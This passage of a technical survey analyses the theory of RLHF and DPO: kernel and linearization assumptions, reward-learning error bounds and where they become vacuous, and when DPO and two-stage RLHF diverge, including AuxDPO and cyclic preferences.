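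The inner product of two such gradients is the *neural tangent kernel*. When a gradient step raises the log-probability of one response, the log-probability of another changes roughly in proportion to the kernel between them. For the raw entries of a table, the kernel is 1 if the two prompt-response pairs are identical and 0 otherwise, so a table learns nothing about new prompts.

Theorists introduced this kernel to study infinitely wide networks with random starting parameters. Under suitable conditions, such a network's kernel stays constant throughout training, which is called the *lazy* regime. Language models have finite width and start from pretrained parameters, so they may not be in this regime. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) defines the regime for language models by two conditions. *Linearization* means that the first-order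 formula predicts how each training step changes the output. *Fixed features* means that the gradients stay close to their values at the start of training. Both are necessary because a network can be almost linear at every step while its gradients change a lot over thousands of steps.

The two versions of the assumption involve very different numbers of features. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a head may have about 4,000 features, while the linearized version of the model has 7 billion.

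### The error bound for a linear reward

Zhu and colleagues prove the basic result for linear rewards. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that feature vectors have length at most $L$ and that the true weight vector has length at most $B$. Rewards then lie between $-LB$ and $LB$, a range of $2LB$. The learner fits $\theta$ to $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood, which is the usual way to train a reward model. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

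$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward gaps over the pairs that people compared. The paper does not specify the constant $C$. The curvature constant $\gamma$ measures how informative a label is in the worst case. It shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows, for the same reason that the XPO bound contains an exponential factor.

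The paper gives two versions of this constant. The statement of the result has $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB})$, but the gap between two rewards can be as large as $2LB$, and the proof derives

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-2LB}+e^{2LB}}.$$

The version in the proof is correct. It also appears in the paper's theorem on rankings split into pairs, and Cho and Sun's curvature constant agrees with it up to a factor for the spread of the features. The versions differ in an exponent, so the choice between them greatly affects the calculated values.

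### Why the learner has to be pessimistic

A small average error in the reward gaps does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with four responses whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The first two share a feature with a true weight of −1, and the first and fourth share a feature with a true weight of 0.1. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between the first and second responses, which differ only in the feature worth 0.1, so the data give a good estimate of that weight. Only the remaining comparison, between the second and third responses, gives any information about the weight of −1.

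In that comparison, the worse response wins about 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the bad feature a positive weight, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring response will usually pick one of the two worst. Further comparisons between the first two responses do not correct this, so the expected shortfall stays above 0.1 no matter how large $n$ is.

A pessimistic learner keeps every weight vector that fits the data to within the error bound and judges each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these vectors gives it. In the example, the first two responses now score badly because their rewards depend on a weight that the data barely constrain. The fourth response depends on a well-measured weight and keeps its score. Zhu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the pessimistic policy is at most the previous bound times a coverage factor:

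$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\cdot\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v\big]\Big\|.$$

Here the shortfall is in average reward, without a KL penalty, and $\pi^*(x)$ is the response with the highest true reward. The coverage factor measures how far the best policy's average features are from a reference vector $v$, relative to how much the compared responses differed in that direction. The data need to cover only the best policy, a much weaker requirement than covering every policy.

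A learner cannot do this minimization directly for a large network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalizing moves away from the base model has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. This is a plausible reading of the KL penalty, but their theorem covers only the exact pessimistic rule.

### The bound with realistic numbers

A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly has a last hidden layer of width $d = 4{,}096$. With $n = 60{,}000$ comparisons and a failure probability of 1%, which adds only 4.6 to $d$, the square root is about 0.26. If $C$ and the coverage factor are both 1, the size of the bound then depends only on $1/\gamma$.

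No policy can fall short of the best one by more than the range of the reward. A bound above that limit is *vacuous*, meaning it is true but weaker than what we already knew.

| Range of the reward (also the largest possible shortfall) | Bound with $\gamma$ as stated | Bound with $\gamma$ from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 39 |
| 10 | 39 | 5,756 |

With $\gamma$ as stated, the bound is informative for a range of 2 or 5 but vacuous for a range of 10. With the correct $\gamma$, it is vacuous for every range, because it exceeds the largest possible shortfall by at least 17%. The excess is smallest at a range of about 1.5. The formula requires about 9 million comparisons for a range of 2, and about 2 trillion for a range of 10, to guarantee a shortfall of at most a tenth of the range.

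The values for $C$ and coverage are convenient choices, and the true ones could be larger or smaller. When the bound is vacuous, this theorem gives no reason to think the reward model is good, but that doesn't mean the model is bad.

Part of the bound cannot be improved. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method has a shortfall of at least a constant times the coverage factor times $\sqrt{d/n}$. The worst-case examples in their proof have small rewards, so the result leaves open whether the bound must grow exponentially with the reward range.

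For the linearized version of a 7-billion-parameter model, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 340 before dividing by $\gamma$, so a useful theorem about a linearized network has to depend on something other than the number of features.

Zhu and colleagues also extend the error bound to rewards that are not linear in the parameters, but this adds a term that does not shrink with more data. Suppose the range is 2, the gradient and the parameter vector have length at most 1, and the second derivative is at most 0.01. Then the bound on the error in the reward gaps never falls below about 0.32 times the unspecified constant, however many comparisons people provide. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove this floor.

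### Rates without the dimension

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that the shortfall in the KL-regularized objective shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, with no explicit dependence on the dimension $d$. They analyze the trained policy directly, using *algorithmic stability*, instead of how accurately the learner estimates $\theta$. If replacing one training prompt barely changes how well the learned policy scores on any prompt, then its score on the training prompts is a reliable estimate of its score on new ones.

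The learning problem is easier than Zhu and colleagues' in one important way, because the learner sees the true reward of every response instead of inferring it from comparisons. So $n$ counts prompts, and human labels add no noise. The true reward is again linear in fixed features, and the policies are linear softmax policies with the same features.

The theorem also assumes *feature coverage*. The training prompts determine a set of directions in which the features of possible responses vary. The feature vector for every prompt and response must lie in those directions except for a remainder, and the largest remainder must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. The weights in the other directions then hardly matter. Li and colleagues contrast this with full coverage, where the average variation reaches every direction in feature space. Under full coverage, the learner can recover $\theta^*$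 exactly, but their theorem requires $n$ to grow in proportion to $d$.

Coverage can fail easily. Suppose one feature records whether a response recommends a drug dose, and for each training prompt, either all possible responses do so or none do. The training data then contain no information about the feature's weight, and adding more prompts about cooking or programming does not reduce the remainder, so the bound cannot shrink to zero. If feature vectors and true weights have length at most 1, so that rewards range over 2, a permanent remainder of just 0.001 contributes about 0.67 to the bound before the logarithmic factors. At $n = 60{,}000$ and a failure probability of 1%, those factors multiply this contribution by 58. One of them is $\log n$, so this part of the bound slowly increases with more data.

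The bound also depends on the dimension through a constant that grows as the smallest variance in any covered direction shrinks. Feature vectors of length at most 1 have a total variance of at most 1, so if they vary in $k$ directions, the variance in at least one of them is no more than $1/k$. With 4,096 covered directions and 60,000 prompts, the bound is at least 9.3 before the logarithmic factors, even with perfect coverage. With those factors, it is vacuous even for $k=1$. The result is informative about the rate of improvement, and perhaps about why extra unused features do little harm, but it gives no useful guarantee for a policy trained on a realistic number of prompts.

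In the same setting, Li and colleagues assume that the feature vectors of all the responses to a prompt are linearly independent, although they do not list this assumption in the statements of their main theorems. Linear independence allows at most $d$ responses per prompt, which is 4,096 in this example, compared with $10^{1000}$ in the earlier calculation.

They extend the theorem to policies trained by gradient ascent. Their analysis matches the $1/\sqrt n$ rate after $n^2$ steps on the full dataset, or $n^4$ steps on one prompt at a time. For 60,000 prompts, that is 3.6 billion steps or about $10^{19}$ steps, respectively. Their experiments, which are simulations with 24 and 32 features, agree with the predicted rate. Linearity doesn't make the computation easy in general, because Foster and colleagues' lower bound on sampling applies to linear softmax policies.

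### How linear is fine-tuning in practice?

Malladi and colleagues tested the lazy regime on 14 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, on 16 or 64 examples per label. For comparison, they also solved each task with the kernel of the pretrained model, which amounts to fitting a linear model with the pretrained model's gradients as features.

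The kernel came close to ordinary fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 also met both conditions for the lazy regime. With 64 examples per label, fine-tuning by gradient descent reached 89.7% accuracy on one sentiment task and the kernel reached 89.2%. On another, the kernel did slightly better.

The kernel did much worse than fine-tuning on other tasks. On TREC, which involves classifying questions by type, fine-tuning reached 93.2% and the kernel 77.8%. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 77.3% and 65.5%. On all four tasks of SNLI's kind, the gap between the methods was wider with 64 examples per label than with 16, though on TREC it was narrower. The wider gaps are a worrying sign for preference training, which often uses tens of thousands of comparisons.

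Malladi and colleagues explain the failures by how naturally each task fits what the model learned in pretraining. They presented most tasks as fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as a review followed by "It was" and a gap for "great" or "terrible". For TREC they added only a colon, which gave little information about the task, so the model's parameters had to move further. They also prove that if an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task, then under suitable conditions fine-tuning becomes lazy as the network gets wider. The explanation fits most of the results, but Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand the results on the sentence-pair tasks.

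The tests were also fairly lenient. A task passed the linearization test if the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so a theorem about the linearized model might not apply to up to half of that improvement.

Developers can also push training toward the lazy regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2$ for moving the parameters. Without the penalty, their bound on how far the parameters can move grows in proportion to training time $t$. With it, the bound levels off at a value proportional to $1/\lambda$. From this they derive a bound on the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearized version:

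$$\|f_{w_t}-\bar f_{\bar w_t}\|\;\le\; b\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right).$$

The factor $b$ depends on the initial error, on $\lambda$ and on how sharply the network and its gradients can change near the base model. The bound grows with training time even when the penalty is strong, so it can guarantee near-linear behavior only for a limited time. The proof also assumes squared loss and gradient descent, while the experiments use the more common cross-entropy loss and a different optimizer.

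The experiments used RoBERTa-base trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains small low-rank additions to them. On CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 reduced the distance from the linearized model from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80%. At $\lambda = 50$, the distance was 1.06, but accuracy fell to 75%. On the sentiment task SST-2, $\lambda = 10$ reduced the distance from 2.79 to 2.30 with almost no loss of accuracy.

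On SST-2, however, weaker penalties made fine-tuning less linear. With $\lambda=0.5$, the parameters moved only 0.70 from their starting values, compared with 2.52 without a penalty, but the distance from the linearized model rose to 3.33. Keeping the parameters close to the base model therefore doesn't always make fine-tuning more linear. A strong penalty did so on both tasks, but too strong a penalty reduced accuracy.

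### Low rank is not the same as fixed features

The models' outputs also provide evidence for linear structure. Language models compute the scores of possible next tokens as a linear function of their last hidden layer, but this covers only one token at a time. Golowich and colleagues found approximate low-rank structure across longer continuations, and their measurements indicate how strong it is.

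The patterns in each matrix of log-probabilities can be ranked by size. In OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the size of the $i$-th pattern falls roughly as $i^{-0.536}$. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns achieves a given accuracy however large the matrix becomes. When it is below 0.5, high accuracy requires a number of patterns proportional to the size of the matrix, which is exponential in the length of the text. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of 0.374 before training. The matrices covered up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, and the exponent hardly changed with their size, so it may well stay about the same for much larger sets of text.

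But an exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the power law held exactly in an infinite matrix, it would take about 8,600 patterns to account for half of the matrix's squared size, and more than $10^{13}$ to account for 90%. These figures are very sensitive to the exponent, but they show that a "fixed" rank can still be far too large for a useful bound.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm that provably learns a copy of any model with approximately low logit rank. The algorithm queries the model for its scores on chosen texts. Samples of the model's text would not be enough in general, because low-rank models can encode problems that cryptographers believe are hard to learn from samples. The result does not carry over to preference learning, because human comparisons contain much less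 information than a model's scores.

Low rank alone also doesn't satisfy the linear softmax assumption, because the theorems require features that are known before training begins. Suppose the log-probability matrices of the base model and the trained model both have rank at most $r$. Their difference, which describes the effect of preference training, then has rank at most $2r$, so it is linear in some set of features. But some of those features may come from the trained model, in which case they aren't known in advance.

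### When the linear model is a fair approximation

The assumption is easiest to defend for a reward head trained on frozen features. The only serious doubt is whether those features can express what people want. Developers can get some evidence on this by also training a reward model with all its layers updated. If that model predicts held-out comparisons much better, the frozen features are missing something that matters to raters.

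For a whole network, the linear approximation is reasonable when training is short, the learning rate is small and the task is close to what the base model already does. A strong penalty on parameter movement can help. The KL penalty in preference learning limits changes in response probabilities, not parameters, so it is not a direct replacement. A model could keep similar outputs on common prompts while its gradients change considerably.

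The approximation has much less support for long reinforcement learning runs, especially ones meant to teach a model something new. Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel was weakest on tasks that seemed to require more adaptation. Their experiments and those of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used small models and labeled classification data, so they don't show how far RLHF or DPO moves the features of a large model. Zhu and colleagues expect the features to "change slowly" in practical fine-tuning, and leave valid error bounds for slowly changing features as an open problem.

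Developers could run Malladi and colleagues' linearization test on a preference-trained model. They would use the first-order formula to predict the new log-probabilities from the change in the model's parameters, then measure how much of the improvement on held-out comparisons the prediction reproduces. If it reproduces little, a theorem about linear softmax policies with the base model's gradients as features does not describe that training run.

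## Are RLHF and DPO still equivalent when the policy is not a table?

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum when the policy is a table. A language model, however, may be unable to represent the true reward as an implicit reward. DPO then fits a substitute reward, and the resulting policy may differ from the one RLHF produces.

### What DPO fits when it cannot fit the true reward

Gopalan and colleagues prove which substitute DPO picks. They assume unlimited comparisons, raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and an optimizer that finds the exact minimum. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy family can express, and let $n_{x,y,y'}$ be the number of times raters compared responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. Write $p^*$ for the true probability that $y$ wins and $p^r$ for the probability that a reward $r$ implies. DPO then finds

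$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'}\,\|\,p^{\,r}_{x,y,y'}\big).$$

This is a projection of the true reward onto the rewards the policy can express, weighted by how many times raters compared each pair. With a tabular policy, every term in the sum can be zero at once, so the weights make no difference as long as the data connect all the responses. In a restricted family, a better fit on one pair can mean a worse fit on another, and DPO gives more weight to the pairs that raters compared most often. The choice of pairs therefore affects the final policy even with infinite data.

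### A three-response example

Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can go in an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The base model has $\theta=0$, so each response has probability one third and the expected reward is 1. The expected reward rises above 1 only if $\theta$ is negative, which moves probability toward the second response.

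The implicit rewards, up to a shared constant, are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The reward of response 1 is higher than that of response 3 by 1, so DPO sets $\beta\theta$ close to 1. With $\beta=2$, this gives $\theta=0.5$ and probabilities of about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The expected reward falls to about 0.88, and response 2, which is the best, becomes the least likely.

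DPO fits the frequent pair almost perfectly here. But the one parameter that raises response 1 also lowers response 2, and there are too few comparisons involving response 2 to outweigh this. Other mixtures of comparisons give very different policies:

| Pairs that raters compared ($\beta=2$) | $\theta$ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
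| None (base model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Almost all 1 against 3 | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Almost all 1 against 2 | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Almost all 2 against 3 | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| All three pairs equally | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Best policy in the family | −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

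DPO can overshoot as well as move the policy in the wrong direction. When most comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, DPO raises the expected reward a lot, but it moves the policy so far from the base model that the policy scores below the base model on the KL-regularized objective.

Two-stage RLHF avoids both errors if its reward model can represent the three rewards. With unlimited data, even a small share of comparisons involving response 2 then determines that response's reward, and the second stage finds the best policy in the family. More generally, RLHF with the correct reward can't lower the expected reward below the base model's. The base model is in the family and has zero penalty, so the chosen policy's expected reward must be at least as high even after its penalty is subtracted.

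The failure requires a skewed dataset. If raters compare the other two pairs equally often, $\theta$ becomes positive only when more than about 65% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Pairs drawn from the uniform base model would be balanced, and DPO would improve the policy. But developers often train on public datasets whose responses come from other models, so the mix of pairs may not match what their own base model would produce.

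Shi and colleagues give an example that needs no skew. It has, in effect, the same policy family and base model, but the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. A good policy could choose either of the first two responses and largely avoid the third. With $\beta=0.1$, such a policy scores about 0.89. In DPO's preference data, the first two responses are equally good, and the policy's single parameter can't raise both of them relative to the third. DPO therefore stays at the base model and scores 0.67, whatever the value of $\beta$. Shi and colleagues also prove that a gap can remain for *online DPO*, which draws new pairs during training from distributions based on the current policy, even with a sampler designed to make the loss resemble the KL-regularized objective.

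These examples show that the equivalence can fail even without noise, scarce data or poor optimization. In a transformer, a conflict is more likely to arise between responses to different prompts than among three responses to one prompt. Millions of small compromises might cancel out or add up.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, based on the fact that RLHF ignores some features of the reward. When $\beta$ is large, the policy stays close to the base model, and RLHF's best step depends on the reward only through the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the base model's responses. Adding an offset $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward leaves that step unchanged if

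$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]=0.$$

AuxDPO adds such offsets to the implicit reward when fitting the comparisons. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and developers discard them after training.

In the three-response example, the constraint requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and the offset (1.5, 1.5, 0). All three comparisons now fit exactly, so how often each pair is compared no longer affects the result. In a simulation with 5, 5 and 50 comparisons for the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3, DPO reached $\theta=0.40$ with an expected reward of 0.895, while AuxDPO reached $\theta=-0.50$ with an expected reward of 1.199. With equal counts, DPO reached $\theta=-0.43$ with an expected reward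 of 1.17, and AuxDPO's result was unchanged.

DPO's results in the simulation match $\beta=1$, for which the exact optimum is about $\theta=-1$, not −0.5. AuxDPO finds the optimum of a local approximation that is accurate only for large $\beta$. In this case its score after the KL penalty is only slightly lower, 1.12 instead of 1.15. But the theorem doesn't cover values of $\beta$ such as 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments.

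The theoretical case for AuxDPO is weaker for large networks. The theory assumes many more prompt-response pairs than parameters, so many nonzero offsets satisfy the constraint. In practice, AuxDPO has two offsets per comparison, perhaps several hundred thousand in all, for a model with up to 8 billion parameters. If the gradients for those responses are linearly independent, only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, the implementation replaces the constraint with a penalty on each small batch and adds a term to keep the offsets away from zero. These changes may work well, but the theorem doesn't explain why they would.

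Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, using two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and they made comparisons by pairing the correct answer with a wrong one. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. For the in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. For the out-of-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset. The table shows the percentage change from the base model in how often a model scored the preferred response higher.

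| Model and benchmark | In domain: DPO | In domain: AuxDPO | Out of domain: DPO | Out of domain: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
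| Qwen3-0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons. The other baselines were IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep the preferred response likely. IPO beat AuxDPO for Llama-3.2-1B on out-of-domain MMLU-Pro, with a gain of 14.6%.

The researchers also had Llama-3.1-8B generate answers to MMLU-Pro. The base model answered 25.4% correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, accuracy was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO scored below the base model in some subjects, including law and history. In separate tests that trained only a small part of the network, AuxDPO did much better than DPO. This fits the theory, since a policy with fewer trainable parameters can express fewer rewards.

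The experiments are good evidence that AuxDPO improves on DPO for these models and benchmarks. But they didn't include two-stage RLHF as a baseline, so they don't test whether AuxDPO matches it, which was the purpose of the repair. They also don't test whether the gains come from correcting the projection. One could test both by training an RLHF policy with the same network and comparisons, then varying how often each kind of pair appears. If the theory is right, DPO's results should change more than those of AuxDPO or RLHF.

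### Which method wins under which mismatch

DPO's failure in these examples depends on RLHF having a good enough reward model. With unlimited data and exact optimization, the ranking that Shi and colleagues prove, by score on the KL-regularized objective, depends on which family is too small:

| | Reward family contains the true reward | Reward family does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy family contains the optimal policy** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF may not |
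| **Policy family does not** | RLHF finds the best policy in the family, and DPO may not | Either can win, but they tie if both families express the same rewards |

A small change to the earlier example shows how RLHF can do worse than DPO. The rewards are still 1, 1 and 0, but now the policy is a table and the reward model is restricted, so it must score the third response halfway between the first two. The best fit gives all three the same score, so the second stage has nothing to optimize and RLHF returns the base model. DPO learns the optimal policy directly.

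In every case in the table, each method returns the best policy in the family for the reward it has learned, whether that is an explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward. The better method is therefore the one whose learned reward leads to the better policy. When the reward and policy families express the same rewards, both methods fit the same reward and return the same policy, even if that reward is wrong. In that case, online DPO can beat both in some problems, because new pairs from the current policy change the weights in the projection.

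Shi and colleagues connect these results to published experiments. In some, RLHF with an accurate reward signal beat DPO. In one of the original DPO experiments, DPO beat an RLHF system whose reward model was fairly weak. This pattern is consistent with their explanation, but the experiments also differed in their optimizers, data and tuning, so they are weak evidence for it.

A developer can't look up a real system in the table, because nobody can check whether a network contains the true reward. But there is an argument that the policy usually has the harder job. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy has to choose tokens one at a time, so its probability for each token must account for everything that might follow. Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy as the base model's next-token probability times $e^{q^*/\beta}$, up to normalization, where

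$$q^*(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\big|\;y_{\le t}\big].$$

The average is over the ways in which the base model might complete the response after its first $t$ tokens.

Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if the second is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the first token. The base model gets the second token right half the time after starting with A, but only 1% of the time after starting with B. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy must therefore multiply the base model's odds of A over B by about 50. That factor depends on how the base model behaves after each opening, so the policy has to encode this behavior, but a reward model doesn't.

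### When data are limited

With finite data, a simpler target should take fewer comparisons to learn. Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for responses of two tokens. In their setting, the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and both families contain the right answer. An explicit reward model can use this sparsity, but the target in DPO also includes $q^*$, which depends on the base model and may involve every feature.

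Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the reward gaps over the compared pairs. A reward learner that considers only weight vectors with $k$ nonzero entries has an error of order $k\log d/n$. For DPO, no estimator can do better than order $d/n$ in the worst case. If 5% of $d = 4{,}096$ features matter, $k\log d$ is about 1,700, so the reward learner's error is smaller by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring constants. An earlier study they cite found that 4% to 8% of features were enough for an effective reward model.

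This advantage has only been proved for a method that may be impractical, since searching over sparse weight vectors takes a great deal of computation in general. An efficient alternative, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, has an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is at least around $d^2$, about 17 million comparisons here. At that size, the efficient method's bound is about 0.01 and the rate for DPO is about 0.00024. These bounds therefore don't prove that the efficient method is better than DPO, though it may still be better in practice.

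The experiments are more direct evidence. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 safety-related comparisons, either with DPO or as an explicit reward model, with a linear reward head in place of the output layer. The explicit reward model learned the preferences better, especially with fewer comparisons.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods by the number of features each one needs. They assume linear rewards with $d_R$ features and linear softmax policies with $d_P$ features. Their measure is the shortfall in expected reward, without the KL penalty. Both methods have an extra error because they optimize the penalized objective. Apart from that and some constants, the bounds are

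$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

With 60,000 comparisons and 4,096 features for each method, the RLHF expression is 0.26. The DPO expression is 0.68 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.14 for $\beta=0.5$, so which method has the smaller value depends on $\beta$. For a fixed $\beta$, DPO's bound eventually falls below RLHF's as the data grow.

This ranking is misleading when the two methods use the same features. Both then fit the same logistic regression and return the same policy, provided that limits on the size of the weights don't affect the fit. Shi and colleagues also note that sample complexity doesn't differ in this setting. Since the two policies have the same error, the different powers of $n$ must come from the proofs.

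The dependence on dimension is more informative. If 100 features are enough for the reward but the policy needs 4,096, the RLHF expression falls to 0.04 while DPO's stays the same. This supports the idea that RLHF benefits when rewards are simpler than policies, although it again compares bounds rather than measured errors.

When the linear family can only approximate the true reward, Nika and colleagues' bound for RLHF includes a permanent error of up to twice the largest mismatch. DPO can avoid this error by lowering $\beta$ as the data grow, if the policy family still contains the optimal policy. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for a weak reward family, but it applies to very large datasets. At a fixed sample size, lowering $\beta$ increases the DPO expression above.

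### Why reinforcement learning might help even when the optima coincide

Developers usually start the reward model and the policy from the same network, so the two families may be about equally expressive. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO have the same ideal optima when the families are equally expressive, yet two-stage methods with online training often do better in practice. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about the raters than the comparisons used to train it, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any.

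To study the gap, the researchers trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO's loss to optimize the policy in both the online and offline methods, so a difference in optimizers couldn't explain the results. They found evidence that several explanations don't fully explain the gap, including better regularization toward the base model, a computational benefit from sampling, and the wider range of data available to a reward model.

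They favor an explanation based on a *generation-verification gap*. In many tasks, such as solving a Sudoku puzzle, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The comparisons may then be enough to learn a simple checker but not a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning turns the checker into a policy and considers only policies that are optimal for some simple checker, while DPO searches the whole policy family. The equivalence theorem compares the exact optima over the full families, so it doesn't capture the benefit of searching fewer policies.

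In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the related claim that implicit rewards rank responses poorly because the model must also learn to generate good ones. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For a margin of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the base model solves a problem once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the trained model may still almost never solve it, even though it ranks all the answers correctly.

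They confirmed this with a task based on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model generated no correct cycles, even though its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on particular words. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of a response, which may be similar for two paraphrases. An implicit reward adds up log-probabilities of specific tokens, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In this respect an implicit reward is a little closer to a table, where each response has its own independent entry.

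They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Implicit rewards were usually less accurate than explicit ones on new comparisons from the same dataset, and on versions with paraphrased or translated responses, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code. So explicit reward models aren't always more robust, and the better choice depends on how the new data differ from the training data.

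The Hamiltonian-cycle result refutes the simple idea that a model must be able to generate good answers before its implicit reward can recognize them. It doesn't refute the explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, because that explanation is about the quality of the final policy. Both papers describe a difference that remains even when the two families can express the same rewards. It comes from what training learns from limited data, which the equivalence theorem doesn't cover.

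### Preferences that no reward can explain

So far, the raters' preferences have come from a true reward function, and the difficulty has been representing or learning it. A larger policy or reward model can help with that, but not if no reward function accounts for the preferences.

Cyclic preferences are the clearest case. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. A cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent. For example, suppose three equally large groups assign A, B and C rewards of (6, 3, 0), (0, 6, 3) and (3, 0, 6). Each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, but in the pooled comparisons A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 64% of the time.

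Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from any Bradley-Terry model. Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the log-odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. Under Bradley-Terry this is a difference of rewards, so the sum around any three responses is zero:

$$f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1)=0.$$

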